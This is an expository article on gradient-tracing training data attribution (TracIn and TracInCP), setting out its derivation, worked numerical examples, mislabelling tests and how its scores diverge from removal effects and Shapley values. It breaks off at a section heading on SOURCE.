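# Why gradient-tracing data attribution can mislead, and how it fares in retraining tests

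## How gradient tracing scores a training example

Training data attribution scores each example in a machine learning model's training set for its influence on something the model does, such as an image classifier's label for one photograph or a language model's answer to one prompt. The query is the example that shows the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a query and a training set and returns a real number for each training example. By convention, a positive number means the example reinforced the behaviour, a negative number means it opposed the behaviour, and a larger absolute value means a stronger influence (Deng, Hu and colleagues, *A Survey of Data Attribution*, 2025). Gradient tracing is one way to calculate these numbers. It follows the small adjustments that training makes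 to a model and adds up how much each example's adjustments changed the model's behaviour on the query. The prototype for these methods is TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020).

People want such scores because simple questions about a model's data are hard to answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, give examples of such questions: whether the training data support a prediction well or the prediction was just random, which portions of the data improved it or made it worse, and which examples caused it. Someone with reliable answers could find mislabelled examples, or examples that an attacker had planted to steer particular predictions. *Traceprop* (2026) adds other uses, including data valuation, copyright and privacy analysis, and machine unlearning,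 which means removing the effect of particular data from a finished model. But a score alone is weak evidence when money or liability depends on the result, and *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that attribution scores alone establish neither copying nor a right to compensation.

Data attribution could also help with safety, because developers who find an unwanted behaviour in a language model could remove the data that produced it and retrain. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes such a case in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. The open model OLMo 2 7B learned during post-training to comply with harmful requests that it had previously refused. Goodfire used probes, not gradient tracing, to trace the change to particular datapoints, and retraining without those datapoints reduced the harmful compliance. But in *Data filtering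 works a lot worse than you would expect*, a project on the later OLMo-3, researchers removed the documents that their attribution methods ranked as most responsible for several behaviours, and this did not work.

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, train the model again and compare the results. For n examples that means n more training runs, which is impractical for a large network. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore separate methods that retrain, usually on chosen subsets of the data, from methods that estimate influence from gradients. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that language models also offer signals that take less computation, such as the model's internal states or word overlap between documents.

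### What one training step does

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1.

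The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly and the others stayed put, so a small move of all the weights against the gradient lowers the loss. Gradient descent repeats such moves many thousands of times. At step t it takes a training example z, computes the gradient at the current weights wₜ, and subtracts a small multiple of it:

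wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is its gradient, and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses one training example or a small group of them. A full pass through the training set is called an epoch. Engineers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training.

A training step on an example z is meant to lower the loss on z. Because all examples share the same weights, the step also changes the loss on other examples, including the query, and TracIn adds up these side effects.

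### From the ideal score to the checkpoint formula

Pruthi and colleagues start from an ideal version. Write q for the query. Each time training uses z, record the loss on q just before and just after the step; the influence of z on q is the total reduction over all those steps:

TracInIdeal(z, q) = Σ [ℓ(wₜ, q) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, q)], summed over the steps t that used z

Suppose the query's loss starts at 2.3 and training takes three steps, on example A, then B, then A again. The loss after each step is 1.9, 2.0 and 1.2. An example's ideal score is the total fall in loss over its steps, so A scores 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 and B scores −0.1. These add up to 1.1, the fall from 2.3 to 1.2. The ideal scores of all training examples always add up to the query's loss at the start of training minus its loss at the end, because each step uses one example and the intermediate losses cancel. Pruthi and colleagues state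 this as a lemma. They took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between a function's values at two points from its gradients along the path between them.

The trouble is that nobody can compute the ideal score for a query that turns up later. Someone would have to choose the query before training and evaluate its loss at every step. So Pruthi and colleagues replace the measured change in loss with an estimate from the gradient. For a small move of the weights, the change in the query's loss is approximately the query's gradient times that move:

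ℓ(wₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ℓ(wₜ, q) + ∇ℓ(wₜ, q) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Gradient descent fixes the move: it is −ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z). Put that in, and the reduction in the query's loss becomes

ℓ(wₜ, q) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

with an error of the order of ηₜ², small as long as the learning rate is small. The sum of this product over all steps that used z is what Pruthi and colleagues call TracIn proper. Its meaning is fairly intuitive. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a step that helps the model on z helps it on q as well. Opposed gradients mean that the step does harm, and at right angles it makes no difference, to first order.

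Real training rarely uses one example at a time. It averages the gradients of a minibatch of b examples and takes one step for all of them. The ideal score breaks down at this point, since there is no obvious way to divide one change in loss among b examples that caused it jointly. The approximation does not have this problem. The step is an average of b gradients, so the estimated change in the query's loss is a sum with one term per example, and each example can simply take its own term:

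TracIn(z, q) = (1/b) Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), summed over the steps t whose minibatch contained z

That still requires the weights at every step, in effect a replay of the whole training run. The practical version, TracInCP, makes do with k saved checkpoints w₁ to wₖ:

TracInCP(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, q), summed over the checkpoints i = 1 to k

The score is the dot product of the two gradients at each checkpoint, multiplied by the learning rate used around that checkpoint and summed over all checkpoints. It leaves out the factor 1/b, but if the batch size b is constant, this rescales every score equally and doesn't change the ranking.

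Using checkpoints requires several assumptions. One is that training visits each example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints, so that the number of terms matches the number of visits. Pruthi and colleagues need this only for an approximate form of their lemma, and they consider the score useful without it. Another is that the learning rate stays constant between checkpoints. The strongest assumption is that gradients at the first checkpoint after a visit can replace those at the visit itself, though many steps may separate the two. The formula therefore treats examples the same whether they came up early or late in an epoch. Pruthi and colleagues see some merit in this, because the order of the examples would be different in another run anyway.

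They also interpret the formula as an estimate of how z would have affected q if the model had trained on z at each of the chosen checkpoints. Under this interpretation, the formula can also score examples that were never in the training set.

The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, which Deng and colleagues point out that developers of generative models rarely use. They usually train with AdamW, an optimiser whose updates also depend on past gradients and are scaled separately for each weight. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) explains that this makes the update nonlinear in the gradient. A minibatch step then can't simply be split into one term per example. Pruthi and colleagues knew that the formula for a single step should change with the optimiser, but expected the practical form of TracInCP to stay the same.

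Anyone using the method must choose which checkpoints to include. Pruthi and colleagues used checkpoints from the ends of epochs. They advise sampling where the loss is falling steadily, and more densely where it falls faster. At the very beginning of training, the loss fluctuates. After convergence, the gradients are tiny and add little, so they caution that using the final model alone could give noisy results.

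Storing and comparing gradients also takes a lot of memory and computation, because each gradient is as long as the list of weights. One remedy is to use only some layers of the network. Another is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector and preserves dot products on average. Fully connected layers also allow an exact shortcut. For examples that pass through the layer once, the dot product of two gradients equals the dot product of the examples' inputs to the layer times the dot product of the error signals that flow back from the loss. These vectors are much shorter than the gradients. In such a layer, two examples therefore get a high score only if their inputs to the layer are similar and they call for similar corrections to its output.

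### A worked example

Take a model with only two weights, a constant learning rate of 0.1 and two checkpoints. At checkpoint 1 the training example's gradient is (2, 1) and the query's is (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. At checkpoint 2 the gradients are (1, −1) and (0.5, 1), and the product is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The score is

0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25

By the first-order estimate, a step on this training example lowered the query's loss by about 0.3 early in training and raised it by about 0.05 later. The score of 0.25 is the net reduction, so it doesn't show that the effect changed sign.

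### Proponents, opponents and self-influence

A training example with a positive score is a proponent of the query, and one with a negative score is an opponent. Earlier work on influence functions called such examples helpful and harmful. Pruthi and colleagues preferred more neutral words because they wanted to discuss mislabelled data, where an example can "help" the model towards a wrong label.

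In one example, Pruthi and colleagues used a text classifier that sorts encyclopedia entries into categories. The query was an entry on Manuel Azaña, a president of the Spanish Republic, which the model correctly labelled as an office holder. Its proponents included an entry on a Swiss federal chancellor. After the researchers filtered out training examples that the model misclassified, the opponents included entries on people labelled as artists who also had some tie to politics, such as the Renaissance poet and politician Mikołaj Rej. This makes sense because a training step that moves the model towards "artist" on a text about a politician also moves it away from "office holder" on a similar text.

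Which examples are proponents depends on the label used in the query's loss. When the model has made a mistake, the proponents are the examples that pushed it towards the right answer if the loss uses the true label, or towards the mistake if the loss uses the model's own answer.

Self-influence is the score of an example on itself. Both gradients in the formula are then the same, so each dot product is the gradient's squared length and the total can't be negative. The training example in the worked case has a self-influence of 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7. Pruthi and colleagues expected mislabelled examples to score high because they are outliers that do little to reduce one another's loss, so each must reduce its own. They tested this by changing 10% of the labels in a training set, each to the wrong label that a trained model scored highest, then training on the result and ranking all examples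 by self-influence. Someone cleaning a real dataset would inspect such a list from the top.

### Neighbouring methods

Grad-Dot is the dot product of the training and query gradients at a single checkpoint, normally the finished model. Deng and colleagues treat it as TracInCP with one checkpoint. Using only one checkpoint can reverse the sign of a score. In the worked example, Grad-Dot at checkpoint 2 is −0.5, so a researcher who kept only that checkpoint would list the training example as an opponent, although its TracInCP score makes it a proponent.

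Grad-Cos is the cosine of the angle between the same two gradients. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) writes it as the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions matter. In the worked example it is about 0.95 at checkpoint 1 and −0.32 at checkpoint 2. LESS, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, keeps TracIn's sum over checkpoints but replaces the dot products with cosines, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes.

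Influence functions start from the finished model and estimate how the query's loss would change if one training example counted slightly more in the training objective. They multiply the training example's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and then take the dot product with the query gradient. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the contribution of directions in which the loss curves steeply, because the weights would hardly move that way, and enlarges the contribution of flat directions. The Hessian of a model with p weights has p² entries, so large networks need an approximation such as EK-FAC, which ignores the curvature between layers, builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices and then corrects the eigenvalues. SOURCE, which approximates how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one, also uses EK-FAC.

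TRAK replaces the network with a linear model whose input features are the network's gradients, shortened by a random projection. Statisticians have long had a good formula for how leaving out one example affects a linear model, and it corrects for features that are correlated across the training set. Plain gradient tracing lacks this correction. TRAK also averages over a handful of separately trained models to reduce noise from the randomness of training.

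Datamodels score training examples without using gradients. In the procedure that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts the output on the query from which examples each subset contained. Each example's coefficient is its score. A good fit can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of retrained models, according to Park and colleagues, who treat the result as an oracle for methods that need less computation to approximate. They measure how well a method does this with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the outputs that the method's scores predict and the outputs of models retrained on random subsets.

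## What the score measures and when a factor counts as spurious

A claim that a training example influenced a prediction can mean three things. It can refer to loss accounting, which is how much the query's loss fell in the training steps that used the example. It can refer to the removal effect, which is how the model's output on the query would change if someone deleted the example and trained again. Or it can mean that the example is about the same thing as the query, for instance because it states the fact that the model repeated. TracIn's ideal score is loss accounting by construction, but people often read it in one of the other two ways. Whether a factor distorts the score depends on the reading.

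In *TracIn*, a blog post about the method, Liu and Pruthi (2021) give an example in which the readings of the score differ. The query is a photo of a zucchini that also shows a seatbelt. Other zucchini photos are proponents and photos labelled "seatbelt" are opponents, as expected, but a photo labelled "sunglasses" is also a proponent. It contains a seatbelt, so training on it helps the model distinguish zucchinis from seatbelts. The positive score is correct as loss accounting, but the photo would be useless to someone looking for pictures of zucchinis, and only retraining could show whether the model needed it.

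*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) names part of this distinction. Contributive attribution means finding the training data that shaped an output, and corroborative attribution means finding sources that support it. A corroborating source need not be in the training set, since a web page written after training can confirm an answer. Loss accounting and removal effects get confused because both are contributive.

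### What the lemma does and does not fix

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe TracIn's perspective as orthogonal to that of the other methods in their survey. Those methods define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks the query's loss during training. TracIn's lemma requires only that the ideal scores add up to the query's total drop in loss, so many different ways of dividing that total among the training examples would satisfy it.

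The removal effect of z compares two finished models:

removal effect(z, q) = ℓ(w₋z, q) − ℓ(w_T, q)

Here w_T denotes the final weights of the original model and w₋z those of a model trained without z. The effect is positive if the query's loss is higher without z. It can't be computed by summing loss changes within the original run, because w₋z comes from a run that never took place. In that run, every gradient after the first missing step would be different, and the model might learn from the remaining examples what it would have learned from z.

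A model with a single weight w can show the gap. Let w start at 0, and let the query's loss be ½(w − 1)², so the best weight is 1. The training set consists of two identical examples, A and B, which have the same loss as the query. Training alternates between them, starting with A, at a learning rate of 0.5. Each step halves the distance from w to 1, which cuts the loss to a quarter. The first step, on A, lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a fall of 0.375. The next step, on B, lowers it to about 0.031, a fall of only 0.094. If training continues until the loss is nearly zero, the falls on A's steps add up to 0.4 and those on B's steps to 0.1. The total is 0.5, as the lemma requires.

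If A is deleted, training on B alone still takes the weight to 1 and the loss to zero, so A's removal effect is zero, and so is B's. If both are deleted, the weight stays at 0 and the loss at 0.5. Read as removal effects, the ideal scores were right for the pair but wrong for each example. They also differed by a factor of four between the two identical examples, only because A came first. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that in real training the scores of two copies can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP gives copies the same score because it evaluates every example at the same checkpoints. That brings it closer to an average over possible training orders, but it still averages each example's share of the change in loss, not the effect of removing it. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare seven methods and list all but two, one of them TracIn, as estimating the effect of leaving one example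 out.

Gradient tracing has some direct support as a way to account for changes in loss. Pruthi and colleagues trained a small network with 240,000 weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and compared the measured change in loss at each training step with the first-order estimate for that step's minibatch. Over 100 test images, the correlation was 0.978. The comparison covers only whole minibatches, so it can't check how the estimate divides a change among the examples in a batch, because no measured quantity corresponds to each example's share. Using checkpoints instead of every training step adds further error. In the same experiment, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, and using more checkpoints improved the match.

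*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) divides each step's loss change among the batch's examples differently. It considers how the loss would have changed if the step had used only some of those examples, and it averages each example's contribution over such subsets. These values also add up to the total fall in loss over the run. TracIn is therefore not the only method with this sum property, and the property can't be used to decide which division is right.

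### The argument from duplicates

Pruthi and colleagues knew that their score did not measure the effect of removing an example, and they considered this an advantage. They argue that training sets often contain copies or near copies, and that deleting one copy probably changes nothing because the others remain. A method that faithfully estimates the effect of deleting one example will therefore give every copy a score near zero, even though the copies together may be the reason for the prediction. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that it is better to explain how the loss got from its starting value to its final one than to consider what would happen if one example were dropped and the model retrained.

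Later work supports the premise. *Integrated Influence* (2025) argues that leaving an example out suppresses only the information unique to it, because whatever it shares with other examples survives in them. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove an extreme version. In their model, the data fall into groups of interchangeable points, and the learner needs only one member to handle the whole group. If every group has at least two members, deleting any one point from the full set has exactly zero effect, so every score is zero even though the learner depends on the data for everything it can do.

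But the duplicates argument applies only to removing a single example from an otherwise complete training set. One can also ask what happens when a whole group is removed, or when the model trains on a random half of the data. *MAGIC* (2025) defines the task more broadly, as predicting a model's behaviour from the choice of training data. In the example above, a prediction for all possible training sets would show that either A or B is enough and that the loss stays at 0.5 if both are missing. This includes everything that the removal effect misses according to the duplicates argument.

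The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, combines such a set of removal effects into one number per example. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, proposed it for valuing data after rejecting the leave-one-out effect as unfair. It averages the difference an example makes when added to smaller training sets of every size. Adding A is worth 0.5 if the set is empty and nothing if B is already there, so A's Shapley value is 0.25.

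| | Ideal TracIn score | Effect of removal from the full set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People who want to act on the scores need to know removal effects of some kind. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop repeating a private phone number that appears in three documents. TracInCP may well rank all three near the top, which helps the developer find them and is more useful than three zeros. But the ranking doesn't reliably predict what deleting them would do. If the developer deletes the first two and expects the problem to shrink by two thirds, the third may be enough for the model to keep repeating the number.

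The same difficulty arises when scores are used to select training data. If copies get equal scores, picking the top-scoring points will fill a small training set with copies of whatever ranks highest. Bai and Zhi calculate how many groups the selection covers when a score, such as the Shapley value, doesn't distinguish between them. With ten large groups of equal size and room for ten points, picking the top ten amounts to a random draw and covers about 6.5 groups on average, while a procedure that accounts for earlier picks covers all ten. In an experiment with ten groups, selection by Shapley value covered 6.0 and the procedure that accounts for earlier picks covered 9.7.

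*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) gives an example of pruning, which aims to delete the least valuable training points first. Eight training points form four clusters of three, two, two and one, and the model gets a cluster's test points right as long as at least one training point from that cluster remains. Leave-one-out gives value only to the point that is alone in its cluster, so deleting every point with zero value would lose three of the four clusters. The Shapley value divides each cluster's value among its members, so the points in the cluster of three look least valuable. Deleting them first loses that whole cluster while two others each still have a redundant point. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, pruning by the closely related Banzhaf value beat random pruning until about half the data was gone. After that, values estimated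 from 10,000 trained models did clearly worse than random pruning, although values from only 1,000 models still did slightly better. Using more models made the estimates more precise, but this didn't help because the Banzhaf value was the wrong quantity for pruning.

The duplicates argument supports a broader conclusion than the one Pruthi and colleagues drew. An example's value depends on which other examples are present, and no single fixed number can express that dependence, whether it comes from gradient tracing, leave-one-out or Shapley values. One response is to score sets directly. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score a subset by how much more uncertain the model would become about the query without it. This score agrees with classical influence scores for single examples, and for subsets it favours diverse examples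 over near copies.

Payment is perhaps the hardest case. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) considers a scheme that pays data suppliers in proportion to their influence on a model's outputs. If two suppliers deliver the same document, leave-one-out pays neither. The ideal TracIn score could pay one four times as much as the other because of the training order. An equal split seems fairer, and both TracInCP and the Shapley value give one. But a buyer deciding whether to renew both contracts should know that removing one copy would have no effect.

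Removal effects are also hard to measure for single examples, because they are tiny compared with the randomness of training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment that retrained a small network on a dataset about concrete, with different single examples removed. The outputs were so noisy, and differed so little depending on which example was removed, that the predicted effects had a correlation close to zero with the measured ones. Averaging over a very large number of runs revealed small but real differences that a single retraining run could not have shown, and a method that differentiates through the whole training process could predict them.

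### Spurious relative to what?

A factor is spurious if it changes the attribution score without a matching change in what the score is taken to measure. People take the score to measure three different things, so calling a factor spurious requires specifying which one.

For loss accounting, the standard is the loss that training actually produced. The choice of checkpoints is an obvious candidate for a spurious factor, because changing it changes the TracInCP score but not the training run. For removal effects, the standard is a retrained model. An example's place in the training order is then spurious if the user cares about the average over many possible orders, as with A and B, but it is a real factor in an account of the one run that took place. For relevance in meaning, the standard is a reader's judgement of what two texts or images are about, and retraining is irrelevant to it.

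The same factor can therefore be spurious when the score is meant to find examples with related meaning, but real when it is meant to predict the effect of removing examples. For example, a language model might answer a multiple-choice chemistry question with a single letter, and the highest-scoring training examples might be history and law questions whose answers are also single letters. The shared format is spurious to someone looking for the source of the model's chemistry knowledge. But if developers removed every example in that format, the retrained model might well answer in a full sentence, and the probability of the single-letter answer, which is the output the score was explaining, would drop.

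The size of the removal matters here too. If thousands of examples share the format, deleting one has no measurable effect, for the same reason that deleting one duplicate has none. A high score for each example would then be misleading about the effect of removing it alone, but could still be informative about the group. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture are different counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one doesn't support conclusions about another.

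Factual questions produce less artificial cases. Matlin and colleagues note that studies of fact tracing, which look for the training texts behind a model's factual answers, find influential texts that never state the fact in question. These texts support the answer through general expectations about the entity or the relation. For example, a model might name Warsaw as someone's birthplace partly because its training data mentions many other people with Polish names who were born there. Such texts can't be cited as evidence for the fact, but they may correctly explain why the model answered as it did. Conversely, a sentence that states the fact is fully relevant, but removing it can have no effect if the training set contains a hundred other copies.

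A list of odd-looking proponents is therefore weak evidence against an attribution method. It shows that the score is a poor guide to meaning, but TracIn's derivation doesn't imply that it would be a good one. Showing that a factor is spurious for removal requires changing the training data and retraining. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues (2025) that partly did this, using influence functions with EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a small language model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores mixed the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated unusual words in harmless text. After the researchers corrected for this and penalised clusters of high-scoring words during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten. This is good evidence that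 the original scores contained something spurious for removal, but it doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because the researchers also switched from deleting documents to suppressing particular words.

### The mislabelling test

In the main quantitative comparison in the original TracIn paper, from 2020, Pruthi and colleagues used self-influence, an example's score on itself, to look for labels they had altered. This test did not directly address any of the questions above. On CIFAR-10, they altered 5,000 of the 50,000 training labels (10%), which lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%.

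TracInCP placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of its ranking. Checking those 10,000 images by hand would have uncovered over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 if the images had been in random order. Two rival methods, influence functions and representer points, each found less than 50%. Representer points splits a prediction into contributions from the training examples using the network's last layer. Correcting the labels found by TracInCP also improved the classifier more than correcting those found by the other two methods.

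The competing methods used only the last layer. For influence functions, this was because the Hessian of the whole network required too much computation. TracInCP also used only the last layer, so it had no advantage in that respect, but the result does not show how influence functions would have done on the full network. On MNIST, the researchers could apply both methods to all the weights, and TracIn again did better. However, their influence function estimates were noisy in that experiment, and the procedure sometimes failed to converge.

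TracInCP had the advantage of using several checkpoints. By the end of training, the CIFAR-10 model fit 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones, so the loss on those mislabelled images had become small. At earlier checkpoints the model would not yet have fit many of the wrong labels, which probably explains part of TracInCP's lead. Pruthi and colleagues also found that different checkpoints exposed different errors, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th and more trucks at the 150th.

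The mislabelling test is relevant to cleaning a dataset, and TracInCP's result on it is strong, but it provides almost no evidence about influence between different examples. Self-influence depends only on the length of an example's own gradients, so the test doesn't measure whether the gradients of two different examples point in similar directions, which is the basis for naming proponents and opponents. A method that ignored the query and always scored each training example by its self-influence would match TracInCP exactly on this test, yet it would return the same list of "influential" examples for every prediction.

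*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) reproduces results from an earlier study that confirm how easy the test is. The task was again to find mislabelled MNIST digits, and the measure was the chance that a mislabelled image ranks above a correctly labelled one. TracIn with ten checkpoints did best, at 99.7%. A computationally intensive version of influence functions reached 98.9%, and random projection of the final model's gradients to 100 numbers, with no correction for curvature, reached 98.6%. Such a projection roughly preserves a gradient's length, so length was evidently almost all the task required.

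Rarity is a spurious factor when self-influence is used to find wrong labels. Liu and Pruthi report that self-influence is high for rare examples as well as for mislabelled ones. One correctly labelled photo of an oscilloscope scored high because it showed only the wave on the screen and not the instrument. Deleting the highest-scoring examples without checking them would remove unusual but valid data.

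Mucsányi and colleagues defend tests of this kind by arguing that users may not want agreement with retraining. If a self-driving car has killed a pedestrian, they say, the investigators want to find the training data responsible, and it doesn't matter how well a method approximates removal and retraining. This is right about label cleaning, where the goal is the list of errors itself. It is less convincing about the car, because "responsible" needs a definition, and engineers who intend to prevent the next accident by changing the data need to know what the change will do.

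The original paper offered only informal evidence about pairs of different examples. Pruthi and colleagues looked at a random sample of digits and found that TracInCP's proponents resembled the query. This suggests that the proponents were relevant, but it doesn't show what removing them from the training data would do. Testing removal directly takes far more work. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and only 1,024 training sequences. The researchers picked 50 sequences at random before computing any attribution scores, so the test wasn't limited to top-ranked proponents. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen sequences. Measuring the effects of 50 examples on 487 queries therefore took 2,550 training runs.

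## What the score leaves out about later training

Retraining without an example is one way to find the effect of removing it. Another is to estimate how skipping the example would have changed the final weights, by following that change through every later training step. This estimate is approximate, but its formula can be compared with TracIn's term by term.

### Following one step to the end of training

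Suppose that training uses z only at step t. Imagine a second run that skips this step but is otherwise identical, with the same data in the same order. The step would have changed the weights by −ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), so just after it the second run's weights differ from the original ones by

δ = ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

Both runs then take the next step on the same data. Because they start from different weights, they get different gradients. If δ is small, the gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's data. The second run therefore subtracts an extra ηHδ, and the difference between the runs becomes

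δ − ηHδ = (I − ηH)δ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Each later step multiplies the difference by another matrix of this form, with its own learning rate and Hessian. Write Mₜ for the product of these matrices over all the steps after t. At the end of training, the two sets of weights differ by about Mₜδ, and the query's loss differs by about the final query gradient times Mₜδ. If training used z several times, the contributions add up:

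removal effect(z, q) ≈ Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(w_T, q) · Mₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z), summed over the steps t that used z

With minibatches, each term also has the factor 1/b. According to *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Hara and colleagues introduced this estimate in 2019 under the name SGD-influence. TracIn's formula for the same steps is

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

TracIn's score differs from the longer formula in two places. It omits Mₜ, which amounts to replacing that product with the identity matrix, as if later training left every change to the weights intact. It also takes the query gradient at wₜ, the weights at the time of the step, while the removal effect needs the gradient at w_T, the weights at the end of training. TracIn therefore estimates how the step affected the query's loss at the time, while the longer formula estimates how much of that effect remains in the finished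 model.

The identical examples A and B, which individually had zero removal effect, show why later training matters. The curvature is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so each later step halves any difference in the weight. Skipping the first step, on A, puts the weight 0.5 behind, but ten steps later the gap is only about 0.0005. The final query gradient is close to zero as well, so the estimated removal effect is also nearly zero, as it should be. TracIn's first-order formula, however, assigns that step a score of 0.5.

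TracIn's formula is a sum over training steps, so the order of the terms doesn't affect the result. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, call this a hidden additive assumption. If the loss changes at a single step, the formula for the change in the final weights has only one term, although the change should affect every later step. Their corrected equation adds a second sum to TracIn's, in which each step's Hessian multiplies the difference in the weights that has built up so far. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) notes that leaving out this second sum avoids computing a Hessian at every step.

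*Simfluence* (2023) describes the same gap in terms of losses. It treats attribution methods as simulators of a training run. A step can have an additive influence, which changes the query's loss by a fixed amount, or a multiplicative influence, which scales the remaining loss. TracIn's ideal score has only additive terms. With A and B, every step cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value, so a multiplicative simulator could give both examples the same influence, while an additive score has to be higher for A because it came first. However, as Schioppa and colleagues point out, researchers have to fit a new simulator for each query.

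### Steep and flat directions

How much the missing product matters depends on the curvature of the loss. For example, a model might have two weights and a Hessian that stays constant during training. The curvature is 1 along the first weight, which is the steep direction, and 0.01 along the second, which is the flat one. Training takes 20 steps at a learning rate of 0.5.

Each later step multiplies a difference in the steep direction by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a difference in the flat direction by 1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995. After the 19 steps that follow the first one, only 0.5¹⁹, or about 0.000002, of the difference the first step made in the steep direction remains, compared with 0.995¹⁹, or about 0.91, in the flat direction.

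Suppose the training example has the same gradient at all 20 steps. If we multiply what remains of each push by the learning rate and add up the results, the total multiplier is about 1.0 for the steep direction and 9.5 for the flat one. TracIn counts every push in full, so its multiplier is 20 × 0.5 = 10 for both.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose example X has the gradient (2, 0), entirely in the steep direction, example Y has (0, 1), and the query gradient is (1, 1) throughout training. TracIn gives X a score of 20 and Y a score of 10. The formula with the product gives about 2.0 for X and 9.5 for Y, so removing Y should have nearly five times the effect of removing X. A longer run widens the discrepancy. After 2,000 steps, the correct multipliers are about 1 for the steep direction and 100 for the other, while TracIn's is 1,000 for both.

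The Hessians in the product are computed on the data that training uses after z. A direction is steep if moving the weights along it would quickly raise the loss on those later examples. Their gradients then push the weights back. The missing product therefore describes how the rest of the training data compensates for removing z. Duplicates are the clearest case, but any set of examples that constrains the weights in the same direction will have this effect.

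Later training can also amplify a push. The loss of a neural network usually curves downwards in some directions, and in those directions each step multiplies the difference by more than one. With a curvature of −0.1 and the same learning rate, the factor is 1.05, so the first push grows about 2.5-fold over the remaining 19 steps. The most negative curvature Schioppa and colleagues measured in their image classifiers was about −5. They also found that the effect of a small change to the loss grew faster than linearly with the number of steps, whereas TracIn's sum suggests linear growth at a constant learning rate.

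### Why accurate single steps are not enough

The correlation of 0.978 that Pruthi and colleagues found on MNIST doesn't resolve this criticism, because it concerns single training steps. It can't show whether a step's effect lasts through later training.

In the run with A and B, the estimated fall is 0.5 at the first step and 0.125 at the next, while the measured falls are 0.375 and 0.094. Every estimate in that run is four thirds of the measured fall, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though removing either example has no effect. Even a perfect correlation between single-step quantities therefore can't show that the scores predict removal.

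Smaller steps don't solve the problem either. Training the two-weight model for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 makes each first-order estimate far more accurate, but the correct multipliers are still about 1.0 and 9.5, and TracIn's is still 10 for both. How much an example's effect fades depends on the learning rate times the number of steps, which hasn't changed.

### How SOURCE restores the missing term

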